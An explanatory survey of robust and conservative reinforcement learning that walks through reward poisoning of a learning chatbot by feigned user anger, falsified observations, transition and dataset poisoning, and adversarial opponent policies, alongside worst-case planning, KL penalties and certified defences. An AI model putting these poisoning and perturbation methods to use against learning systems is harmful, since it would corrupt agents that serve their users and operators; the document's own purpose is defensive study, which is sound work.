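# Conservative and Robust Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Inputs

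## Learning agents and the ways an adversary can reach them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Usually, the policy assigns a probability to each available action based on what the agent has observed. The agent gets both its observations and its reward from its surroundings, so anyone who can tamper with either can make it behave badly. An adversarial input is an observation, reward, feedback signal or opponent's move that someone has chosen for that purpose. The term also covers deliberate provocation by users. Conservative and robust methods are designed to limit how much such inputs can change the agent's behaviour.

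*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical chatbot that keeps learning from its users. The chatbot greets a user with a compliment, and software scores the sentiment of the reply, counting gratitude as positive reward and anger as negative. A user who feigns anger therefore teaches the chatbot to stop giving compliments, without breaking into any system. The paper cites the real precedent of Tay, a chatbot that Twitter users taught to make racist and misogynistic remarks shortly after its release.

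### The chatbot as a Markov decision process

The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes its five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and landing in state s′, the transition probabilities P(s, a, s′) of landing there, and a distribution for the first state. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) notes that a conversational agent's state is the history of the conversation. The chatbot's action is its next reply, its reward is the sentiment score of the user's answer, and the transition probabilities describe what users tend to write back. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the odds of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The chatbot meets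 this assumption almost by construction, because its state contains everything anyone has typed.

A policy π earns a stream of rewards, and the usual objective adds them up with a discount:

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The value of a state is this expected sum when the agent starts there. Discounted value matters for the chatbot because a flattering reply might earn thanks now but make the rest of the conversation worse.

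Learning means updating the policy as rewards come in. The chatbot of Zhang, Ma and colleagues does not come with a learning rule, but the agent in their formal analysis uses Q-learning, a standard method that fits the example well. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that follows from action a in state s, and after each step it moves that estimate a fraction α of the way towards what has just happened:

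new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ open to it in the next state. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimate. With a small probability ε it picks at random, so that it keeps exploring.

Suppose the chatbot can open with a compliment, which it rates at 0.5, or a plain greeting, which it rates at 0.3. Let α be 0.1, let thanks score +1 and anger −1, and let the exchange end with the user's answer, so there is no future term. One sincere thank-you would raise the compliment's rating to 0.55. One display of feigned anger lowers it to 0.35, and a second lowers it to 0.215, below the plain greeting. If ε is 0.1, the probability of a compliment falls from 0.95 to 0.05, so honest users have a chance to correct the rating in only one conversation out of twenty.

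### The channels of attack

Feigned anger alters the reward. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) describes a recommender system whose reward is a click, which an attacker can also fake or block. The attacker could instead alter the state by raising the recorded age of a teenage user, or alter the action by slipping an item into the list of recommendations.

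An adversary can also falsify what the agent observes without changing the reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalises this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The adversary replaces the true state s with a false one from a permitted set B(s), which typically contains states close to s. The policy acts on the false state, but the environment moves on from the true one. In the paper's example, a car relies on a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. For the chatbot, the equivalent would be someone altering a few characters of the user's message before it arrives. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists perturbed observations among the most extensively studied attacks on agents that use deep neural networks.

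Attacks on transitions change what follows from an action. Rakhsha and colleagues argue that transitions are the more natural target in some settings, such as inventory management, where market supply and demand drive the state. A group of users could attack the chatbot's transitions by agreeing to turn every conversation hostile as soon as it asks a clarifying question. The chatbot's observations would still be accurate.

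In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a stored dataset, such as last year's chat logs, without interacting with anyone, so an adversary targets the dataset. Corrupting the data, rewards or feedback from which an agent learns is called poisoning. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tampering during data collection from tampering afterwards. A false entry made during collection can alter everything that follows it in the same episode, whereas a later edit affects only the entries that the adversary rewrites.

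The last channel is other players, who may have no access to the agent's inputs. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied simulated humanoid robots, one of which had to run past a blocker to a finish line. The runner had trained by self-play, against old versions of its opponent, which is supposed to make a policy hard to beat. A normal blocker won 47% of games against it. An adversarial blocker, trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner, won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in contorted positions, and seeing it there disrupted the runner's policy. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games, so physical obstruction cannot explain the result.

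These channels overlap in a chatbot. An angry message is a reward signal, part of the next state and another player's move, and it also becomes stored data if the operator keeps logs.

### A cap per round and a corruption budget

Every guarantee against an adversary assumes some limit on what the adversary can do, and papers set that limit either for each round or for the whole of learning. Zhang, Ma and colleagues let the attacker change each reward by at most Δ, with no limit on how many rounds it attacks. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, let the adversary corrupt a total of C episodes, as severely as it likes and whenever it likes, and the agent does not know C. This total is called a corruption budget. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*,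 refine the count by adding up how much the adversary changes rewards and transitions, so that a slightly altered episode counts for less than an invented one. Sun, Huo and Huang impose both kinds of limit, with an attack "power" for each iteration and a "budget" for the number of iterations attacked.

Neither limit implies the other. A cap of 0.1 per answer allows a total disturbance of 100,000 over a million answers. A budget of 100 rules that out, but it still lets the adversary turn sincere thank-yous into displays of anger in the chatbot's first fifty conversations, when its estimates are easiest to move. A cap alone does little for the chatbot, because a sentiment scale from −1 to +1 already caps every change at 2, and feigned anger fits within that cap. In public use, any fixed budget will eventually be exceeded if one user in a hundred is hostile, because the total corruption grows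 with the number of users.

### Two senses in which "the policy changes"

When people say that an agent's policy changed under attack, they may mean that a fixed policy received different input and so produced different actions, or that learning altered the policy itself, so the agent acts differently even on untouched inputs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish these attacks by stage, with evasion attacks happening at deployment and poisoning attacks in training. Gleave's runner faced an evasion attack. Its weights were fixed, which is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

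With chatbots, it is easy to confuse a change in the input with a change in the policy. The state is the whole conversation, so a user who sends forty provocative messages can get a very different reply even if the chatbot's weights are fixed. The next user starts with an empty history and sees the original behaviour. If the operator trains the chatbot on those forty messages, however, its behaviour may also change for the next user.

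Two of the five approaches are applied during training but protect the policy after training ends. Planning for the worst case prepares a policy for the least favourable transitions within some range, and damping trains it to respond only mildly to small changes in its observations. The other three act on the learning process. An update limit caps or penalises how far one training update moves the policy. A reference-policy penalty discourages the learner from moving away from a trusted, normally fixed policy, however many updates it makes. Methods that bound the adversary's total influence change how the learner weighs evidence, so that damage grows only gradually with the corruption budget. An update limit does not restrain a frozen policy's reaction to a strange input, and damping does not stop a policy from learning the wrong behaviour from false rewards.

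### Measuring how far a policy has moved

All of this needs a measure of the distance between two policies, and two measures recur. The total variation distance between distributions P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between them, weighted by the first:

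KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) ).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a chatbot's policy P opens with a compliment 90% of the time and a plain greeting 10% of the time, and training changes it to a policy Q with probabilities of 60% and 40%. With only two actions, the total variation distance is the size of the change in either probability, 0.3. The KL divergence KL(P‖Q) is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.226 nats. KL(Q‖P) is about 0.311 nats, so KL divergence is not symmetric.

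KL divergence also breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. If the chatbot goes from 90% to 60% by way of 75%, the two steps measure about 0.072 and 0.050 nats. They add up to 0.122, little more than half the divergence between the end points. In total variation, the steps are 0.15 each and add up to exactly 0.3, the same as the direct distance. Adding up the KL divergences of successive updates can therefore underestimate how far the policy has moved.

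Total variation is the measure with the plainer meaning for reward. If rewards lie between −1 and +1, two policies that differ by 0.3 can differ by at most 0.6 in expected reward on a single decision. But it is hard to compute for most distributions, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues remark, and they bound it with the KL divergence instead. Pinsker's inequality makes this possible:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( ½ · KL(P‖Q) ).

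For the pair above, the right-hand side is about 0.336, close to the true 0.3. The bound is useful only for small changes, because total variation never exceeds 1 and the bound reaches 1 when the KL divergence is 2 nats. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) makes this point and recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), for larger changes. When two angry answers pushed the chatbot from 0.95 to 0.05, the KL divergence was 2.65 nats. Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 1.15 for that change and Bretagnolle–Huber gives 0.96, while the true distance is 0.9.

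### What "robust" and "conservative" mean

"Robust" means that performance is guaranteed, or at least measured, under the worst disturbance in a stated set. In a robust Markov decision process, this uncertainty set contains possible transition probabilities, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest discounted reward under the least favourable member of the set. Other authors define the set differently. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes robustness to altered observations from the older sense, which concerns transitions. For Liu and colleagues, the set contains every dataset that an adversary could produce with up to r changes, and the guarantee is a lower bound, holding with high probability, on the reward of a policy trained on any of them. The term means little unless the set is specified, since a chatbot that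 is robust to misspellings may still be vulnerable to lies.

A conservative learner is restricted in how far it may move from its current policy, a trusted policy or its data. The term goes back at least to *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002), which called its algorithm conservative policy iteration. A learner can limit how far it moves by bounding the KL divergence between successive policies or by mixing the old policy with the new one, as *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) describes. Sometimes the restriction applies to performance, as in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where the learner must never do significantly worse than a known baseline policy.

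A learner can be conservative or robust without being both. Gleave's runner had frozen weights, so it met even the strictest limit on updates, but it lost 86% of its games to an opponent lying on the floor. A chatbot could instead rebuild its policy from scratch every night using the median user score for each reply, with no limit on how much the policy could change. If fewer than half of a reply's raters lied, the median score would still fall within the range of the honest scores.

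The approaches differ mainly in whether the restriction ever yields the guarantee. An update limit makes each step small, but an adversary who controls the feedback may be able to push thousands of steps in the same direction, and these would add up to a large change in behaviour, called drift. A fixed reference policy seems to prevent drift, provided that a small KL divergence from it still rules out bad behaviour when a strong optimiser is searching for whatever the penalty permits. Slow updates might even help the adversary, who could exploit the agent's predictably late reactions, or corrupt it gradually and rely on it to recover just as gradually. Robust methods avoid some of these difficulties by assuming a limit on the adversary, so their protection depends on whether the real adversary stays within that limit. All of these protections also make the agent less responsive to honest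 users, because a chatbot that learns little from feigned anger will also learn little from justified anger.

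## Planning for the worst case: robust Markov decision processes

Planning for the worst case means choosing the policy whose return is highest under the least favourable transitions in an uncertainty set. In 2005, Garud Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* and Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* developed this idea for sequential decisions. Grand-Clément traces robust Markov decision processes back to a 1973 paper, but credits the two 2005 papers with the model that most of this section describes.

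The planner begins with a nominal model, which is its best estimate of the transition probabilities, and surrounds it with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of alternatives. It then looks for the policy π that solves

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ],

where R(π, P) is the expected discounted reward. This is a game in which the planner commits to a policy and an adversary, whom the literature often calls nature, replies with the least favourable P in the set.

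### The price of caution

Suppose a chatbot can give a plain reply, which is always worth 0.6, or tell a joke, which is worth 1 if it lands and 0 if it doesn't. Jokes have landed 80% of the time, so the nominal value of a joke is 0.8. A robust planner compares the joke's worst-case value with the 0.6 from a plain reply. If the 80% estimate could be wrong by up to 0.1, the joke is worth at least 0.7, so the planner still chooses it. If the estimate could be wrong by up to 0.3, the joke could be worth as little as 0.5, so the planner chooses the plain reply. The two options tie when the possible error is 0.2.

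If jokes land 80% of the time, the planner with the larger set earns 0.6 per decision instead of 0.8, a quarter less. If jokes land only half the time, it earns 0.1 more than it would by joking. Someone who thought these were the only two possibilities and wanted the highest average reward would give up jokes only if they were more than two-thirds sure that jokes land half the time.

The best reason to ignore such averages is that they require probabilities, and past frequencies are a poor guide to conditions that an opponent chooses after studying the agent. A worst-case guarantee requires no probabilities over environments, because the policy earns at least its max-min value in every environment in the set. The guarantee also holds if the designer publishes the policy. Grand-Clément proves that for a broad class of sets the maximum and minimum can be swapped without changing the result,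 so an adversary who reads the policy first can do no more damage than one who has to commit first.

### The robust Bellman equation

Ordinary planning rests on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. The robust version adds a minimum over the adversary's options:

v(s) = max over a of [ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′) ) ].

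Here 𝒫(s, a) contains the distributions over next states that the adversary may choose when the agent takes action a in state s.

The inner minimum is often easy to compute. Suppose an action leads to one of three next states, worth 10, 6 and 1 in reward plus discounted future value, with nominal probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The action's nominal value is 7. If the adversary may move the distribution by up to 0.1 in total variation, it does the most damage by shifting 0.1 of probability from the best outcome to the worst, which lowers the value to 6.1. For each state, the planner computes this worst-case value for every action and keeps the highest.

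These sweeps converge for the same reason as in ordinary planning. Each one multiplies the largest error in the value estimates by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 22 sweeps cut that error to less than a tenth of its starting size. However, *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) warns that the computation within each sweep can be prohibitive in practice.

### Why rectangularity makes the problem tractable

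The equation above is valid only if the adversary can choose independently for each state and action. A set that allows this is called sa-rectangular, by analogy with the coordinates of a point in a rectangle, which can vary independently. The planner can then solve each minimisation separately, because the solutions together always form an environment in the set.

Under a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but it must fix the transitions for all of that state's actions together, before it knows which one the agent will take. The agent may then do best by randomising, as in rock-paper-scissors. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states and two actions, the optimal policy picks the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73. Under sa-rectangularity, there is always an optimal policy that does not randomise.

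Without either condition, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Grand-Clément's proof uses an agent that earns a reward only in its home state and an adversary that tries to keep it away for as long as possible. The transition probabilities into each state, like those out of it, must sum to one, which links the adversary's choices across states. The adversary's best possible result is a route that visits every other state exactly once before returning home, and deciding whether a network contains such a route is itself NP-hard.

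Rectangularity is also close to necessary. Grand-Clément shows that a robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting distribution only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, or becomes rectangular once all mixtures of its members are added. A planner who wants a realistic set that links different states must therefore give up the standard method or rely on some special feature of the problem.

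### When the adversary is too strong

Independence lets the adversary combine behaviors that may not occur together in any single real environment. Suppose an unknown share p of users, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.8, prefers short answers and the rest prefer long ones. The chatbot answers two users in turn, and each satisfied user is worth 1. If it gives the first a short answer and the second a long one, its expected total reward is p + (1 − p) = 1, whatever p is. But an sa-rectangular adversary can set p to 0.4 when the answer is short and to 0.8 when it is long, so the mixed plan appears to be worth only 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The planner therefore chooses two short answers, which guarantee an expected reward of 0.8, even though the mixed plan guarantees 1.

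The exaggeration grows with the number of estimates. If a planner has ten independent estimates, each with a 95% confidence interval, a rectangular adversary can set all ten to the unfavourable ends of their intervals at once. The chance that ten independent errors would all be that large in the unfavourable direction is about one in 10¹⁶.

The adversary can also make learning useless. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent does not know which. If the adversary must decide in advance which action is good, the agent can try one, see where it leads, and choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, this earns about 4.29 in total, while tossing a coin every time earns 2.37. If the adversary may choose again at every visit, past results don't help the agent predict the next one, so tossing a coin is optimal.

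Whether a rectangular set is unrealistic depends on where the uncertainty comes from. It is too pessimistic for ordinary ignorance, such as not knowing users' average taste for short answers, because that taste does not change in response to what the chatbot has just done. Hostile users, however, can adapt to the chatbot's actions. Grand-Clément proves that when an adversary sees each state and action before picking the transition, any uncertainty set becomes equivalent to the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains it. A rectangular set is therefore an accurate model of an opponent who adapts at every step.

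### Choosing the shape and size of the set

Most planners use a ball containing every distribution within a chosen distance of the nominal one. The choice of distance determines which errors the planner prepares for.

In the joke example, an error of 0.1 corresponds to a total variation ball of radius 0.1. If the planner instead measures the KL divergence from the adversary's distribution to the nominal one, the same error corresponds to a radius of about 0.028 nats, and an error of 0.3 to about 0.223. The planner gives up jokes once the KL radius passes 0.105. Unlike a total variation ball, a KL ball of this kind gives no protection against outcomes with a nominal probability of zero, because any distribution that gives them positive probability has infinite divergence.

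Wasserstein distance also accounts for how different the outcomes are. It is the smallest average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose users rate a chatbot from 1 to 5. Moving 0.1 of probability from a rating of 5 to 4 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, and moving it from 5 to 1 gives 0.4, although the total variation distance is 0.1 in both cases. A Wasserstein ball suits disturbances that usually turn an outcome into a similar one.

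When the uncertainty comes from limited data, a confidence interval can set the radius. If 8 jokes out of 10 have landed, the usual approximate 95% interval is 0.8 ± 0.25, so the worst case is 0.55 and the robust choice is the plain reply. If 80 out of 100 have landed, the interval narrows to 0.8 ± 0.08 and the joke is the better choice again. Grand-Clément notes that if the set has a 95% chance of containing the true transition probabilities, the policy has at least a 95% chance of earning its worst-case value or more.

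This reasoning fails when the uncertainty comes from an adversary. More data makes the estimate of users' past behaviour more precise, but it does not limit what a hostile group might do next, so the designer has to judge the adversary's capabilities. An adversary who can poison the logs can also move the centre of the ball, and a small radius then restricts the planner to models close to a false one.

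### The cost in data

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning applies the same max-min aim when the agent has to learn the nominal model from samples. The name comes from a version in which the adversary picks a probability distribution over environments instead of a single environment. Grand-Clément shows that this version usually reduces to an ordinary robust problem. If the environment is redrawn at every step and the adversary's options are independent across states, only the average transition probabilities matter.

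Robustness can require more data, depending on how the difference between distributions is measured. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2023), Laixi Shi, Gen Li and colleagues studied a learner that can draw samples from the nominal model at any state and action. They found that the robust problem never needs more samples than the ordinary one with total variation balls, but can need far more with balls based on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of that difference.

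A short calculation suggests why robust learning with total variation needs relatively few samples. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the values of the best and worst states can differ by as much as 100 in the ordinary problem. An adversary with a radius of 0.1 can always send the agent to the worst state with a probability of at least 0.1. This limits the gap to at most 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 9.2, so an error in the estimated probabilities does less harm.

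Learning is much harder if the adversary interferes during training and the learner tries to do better than the max-min value. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, study regret, the reward a learner loses compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight. They cite a result that the best achievable regret over K episodes grows like √((SA)^H · K) when an adversary controls every transition, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per episode falls to 1 only after about 10¹³ episodes. Because of this difficulty, some earlier researchers measured learners against the max-min value instead.

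### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

Researchers have answered the charge of excessive caution by changing the set, the adversary or the objective.

Coupled uncertainty sets exclude combinations of transitions that cannot occur together. In an r-rectangular set, every transition distribution is a known mixture of a few uncertain factors. For example, a chatbot's designer might assume that the proportions of patient and irritable users are known in each situation, but that the reactions of each type are not. The adversary chooses each type's reactions once, and they apply in every situation. If the coupling is correct, the planner gains reward without losing protection against cases that can actually occur. But Grand-Clément shows that planning with these sets is still intractable in general and becomes manageable only under further assumptions, for instance about the rewards. Even with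 a single factor, the best policy may need to remember the past.

Another option is to limit where the adversary can act. Schlisselberg and colleagues call fully adversarial transitions "overly pessimistic", because many systems have only a few weak points, such as one vulnerable router in a network. In their model, an adversary controls the transitions at a fixed number Λ of steps in each episode, and regret grows exponentially with Λ instead of H. With one such step in the example above, their bound on average regret falls to 1 after about 40,000 episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound assumes the learner knows which step is vulnerable. If it doesn't, their method still works, but regret grows like K^(2/3) instead of √K. The model suits a network with a known weak router better than a public chatbot, where a hostile user can attack at any turn.

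A soft adversary can do anything but pays for departing from the nominal model. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, use this idea against altered observations, but the formula also applies to transitions. If the price is α times the KL divergence, the worst case becomes

−α · ln E[ exp(−V/α) ],

where V is the uncertain value and the expectation uses the nominal model. For the joke, α = 1 gives about 0.70 and the planner still jokes, while α = 0.5 gives about 0.59 and it chooses the plain reply. As α grows, the result approaches the nominal 0.8, and as α shrinks to zero, it approaches the worst possible outcome, 0. Extreme disturbances count for less because they are expensive, but the planner loses the firm floor that a fixed set provides. It also has to choose α, which is no easier to justify than a radius.

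Risk measures start from the distribution of rewards. Conditional value at risk, for example, is the average of the worst outcomes up to a chosen fraction. Since 20% of all jokes fall flat, half of the worst 40% do, and the measure gives 0.5. An error of 0.3 gave the same answer because the two approaches are related. Grand-Clément describes how planning with coherent risk measures, a family that includes conditional value at risk, can be rewritten as a robust Markov decision process. Planning with such a measure is therefore still worst-case planning, although "the worst 40% of outcomes" may be easier for a designer to judge than a distance between distributions.

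The simplest compromise is a weighted average of the nominal and worst-case values. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses this average for an adversary who slightly disturbs the agent's actions. With equal weights and an error of 0.3, the joke scores 0.65 and beats the plain reply. Its worst case is still 0.5, so the agent accepts 0.1 less guaranteed reward for a better result under the nominal model. When the two goals conflict during training, Nie and colleagues remove from each goal's update the part that directly opposes the other.

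## Limiting how much an altered observation changes the action

The robust planner in the previous section always has access to its true state, but an adversary who falsifies observations removes that access. The most common defence is to train a policy whose actions barely change when its observation changes slightly.

In the state-adversarial Markov decision process of Zhang and colleagues, the agent acts on a false state ŝ from the permitted set B(s), while the reward and the next state depend on the true state s. For a fixed policy π, the worst-case value of a state is

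v(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of [ Σ π(a|ŝ) · Σ P(s, a, s′) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ · v(s′) ) ],

where the first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. The formula resembles the robust Bellman equation, except that the adversary chooses what the agent sees instead of where its action leads. Repeated sweeps again converge, so in a small environment it is easy to calculate how much harm the worst adversary can do to a given policy. Finding the policy that suffers least is harder, and sometimes no such policy exists.

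### Why there may be no best policy

Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in a ring. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next. It earns a reward of 1 for moving on from the first state or for staying in the second or third, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.99, an undisturbed agent can collect a reward at every step, for a discounted return of 100 from any starting state.

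Now suppose the adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one. It shows the second state when the agent is in the first, and the first when the agent is in the second or third. An agent following the policy that was optimal without an adversary then takes the wrong action every time and earns no reward.

An agent that ignores its observations and tosses a coin earns 50 from every state, because false observations cannot affect it. An agent that always stays is also unaffected, and earns 100 from the second and third states but 0 from the first. No policy matches the better of these two from every state. To earn 100 from the second and third states, an agent must stay there whatever it sees. The adversary can show it the first state, so it must also stay when it sees that state, and it therefore never leaves the first state when it really is there. An ordinary Markov decision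 process has one policy that is best from every state, but here the designer has to decide which starting states matter most.

The coin toss is immune to altered observations, but it gives up half of the reward available when nobody interferes. The proof applies only to policies that depend on the current observation alone, so it doesn't show whether an agent with a memory could do better.

### From a bound on lost value to a training penalty

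The coin-tossing agent loses nothing to the adversary because it acts in the same way whatever it observes. Zhang and colleagues generalise this into a theorem. If V(s) is a policy's value without an adversary and v(s) is its worst-case value, then

max over s of [ V(s) − v(s) ] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) ),

with α = 2 · [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · max |r|.

The proof treats the policy acting on false observations as a second policy and applies a known bound on how much two policies' returns can differ. The square appears because a wrong action immediately lowers reward and also leads the agent into states it would otherwise have avoided. With γ = 0.99, roughly 100 steps matter, and a mistake at any of them can lower the reward on about 100 more.

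The theorem gives a weak guarantee. If rewards lie between −1 and +1 and γ is 0.99, α is about 20,000. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so no adversary can reduce the agent's return by more than 200. The bound is therefore tighter than this limit only if the total variation distance stays below about 0.01 in every state. The theorem's practical use is to identify this distance as the quantity that training should reduce.

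To turn the bound into a penalty, Zhang and colleagues replace the total variation distance with the KL divergence, using Pinsker's inequality, and replace the maximum over all states with a sum over the states that the agent visits. Training then maximises reward minus

κ · Σ over visited s of [ max over ŝ in B(s) of KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) ) ],

where κ sets the weight of the penalty.

The exact form of the penalty depends on the learning algorithm. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which the next section describes, usually draws continuous actions from a normal distribution. If a false observation shifts the mean by d and leaves the standard deviation σ unchanged, the KL divergence is ½ · (d/σ)². For example, a shift of 0.3 in a steering command with σ = 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.18 nats. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) picks a single action for each state, so any change in that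 action makes the total variation distance 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat each action as if it had a little noise added, which makes the penalty proportional to the distance between the two actions. A deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to estimate Q-values and takes the action with the highest estimate. Its penalty reaches its minimum when the action that is best in the true state has the highest estimate by a small margin for every observation in B(s).

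Each penalty contains a maximum, so every training step requires a search for the worst altered observation in B(s). Ordinary gradient ascent cannot start from the true state, because the KL divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. One solution is to add random noise to the search. Another is convex relaxation, which calculates an upper bound on how far the network's output could move anywhere in B(s). Training then reduces that bound instead of the maximum itself.

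### What the penalty achieved in 2020

Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated robots and Atari games. The adversary could change each normalised sensor reading by a fixed amount, for example 0.05 in Walker2d, or each pixel by 1/255 of its range. The table gives average scores per episode, and the score under attack is the lowest from any attack they tried. For each task, the table uses the more robust version of the penalty.

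| Task and algorithm | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Penalised, no attack | Penalised, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,620 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |
| Ant, DDPG | 1,487 | 142 | 2,186 | 2,007 |
| Pong, DQN | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway, DQN | 34 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

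The penalty usually lowered the score only slightly when there was no attack, and in Humanoid it raised the score, perhaps because a smoother policy is easier to learn with 376 sensor readings. Training on attacked observations instead worked badly. A PPO agent attacked in half of its training steps scored only 174 in Hopper, even without an attack during testing.

The results also depended heavily on the attack. In Walker2d, an older attack lowered ordinary PPO's score from 4,620 to only 4,589, so testing with that attack alone would have made the agent look robust. A new attack, which first learned its own estimate of the policy's action values, lowered the score to 914.

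### Building the limit into the network

A penalty encourages smoothness only at the states the agent visits in training, whereas the structure of a Lipschitz network ensures that its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses a network for which that multiple is 1. Each unit adds learned offsets to its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them and forms a weighted average with fixed weights that sum to at most 1. None of these steps can enlarge the largest change among the inputs, so the whole network cannot either.

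This gives a simple certificate, a proof that no permitted attack can change the action. The network assigns each action a score. If no pixel changes by more than ε, no score changes by more than ε, so the gap between the best action and the runner-up shrinks by at most 2ε. If the top two scores are 0.50 and 0.44, the gap is 0.06, so no change of less than 0.03 per pixel (about 7/255) can alter the agent's choice.

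Such networks are difficult to train by trial and error, so Nie and colleagues first train an ordinary agent and record its actions in 100,000 states. The Lipschitz network then learns to copy those actions while widening the gap between its top two scores. In the Atari game RoadRunner, it scored 43,697 without an attack and 40,905 when an attacker could change each pixel by 5/255. In Nie and colleagues' tests, the score of Zhang and colleagues' penalised DQN fell from 45,870 to 3,350 under the same attack, and in Pong it fell from a perfect 21 to −19.75.

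The Lipschitz network lost some reward in a few simpler tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, where the right action can change abruptly. Its certificate guaranteed 99.98% of its actions in RoadRunner, but only against changes of 1/255. The score at 5/255 was measured under a ten-step gradient attack, so a stronger attack might lower it.

### Certifying the return

Guarantees about individual actions guarantee the reward only if they cover every step. Zhang and colleagues could certify every action of their penalised DQN in Pong, which guarantees the final score. In RoadRunner they could certify only 47.5% of actions, and one changed action can lead to states that the earlier guarantees do not cover.

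Randomised smoothing certifies the return directly. The agent adds normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ, to each observation before acting. An adversary who shifts the observation slightly moves only the centre of the noisy observation's distribution, so the old and new distributions largely overlap. If the total shift is at most ε, the total variation distance between them is at most 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With ε = σ = 0.2, this bound is about 0.38. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the noisy policy averages 0.8 without an attack, it averages at least 0.42 under attack. Practical methods get tighter bounds by using the whole distribution of returns.

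In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended such certificates to a designer who dislikes risk. They value an uncertain return X at

(1/β) · ln E[exp(βX)], with β < 0.

This is the soft adversary's formula from the previous section with α = −1/β. At β = −0.7, an even chance of 0 or 1 is worth about 0.41 instead of 0.5.

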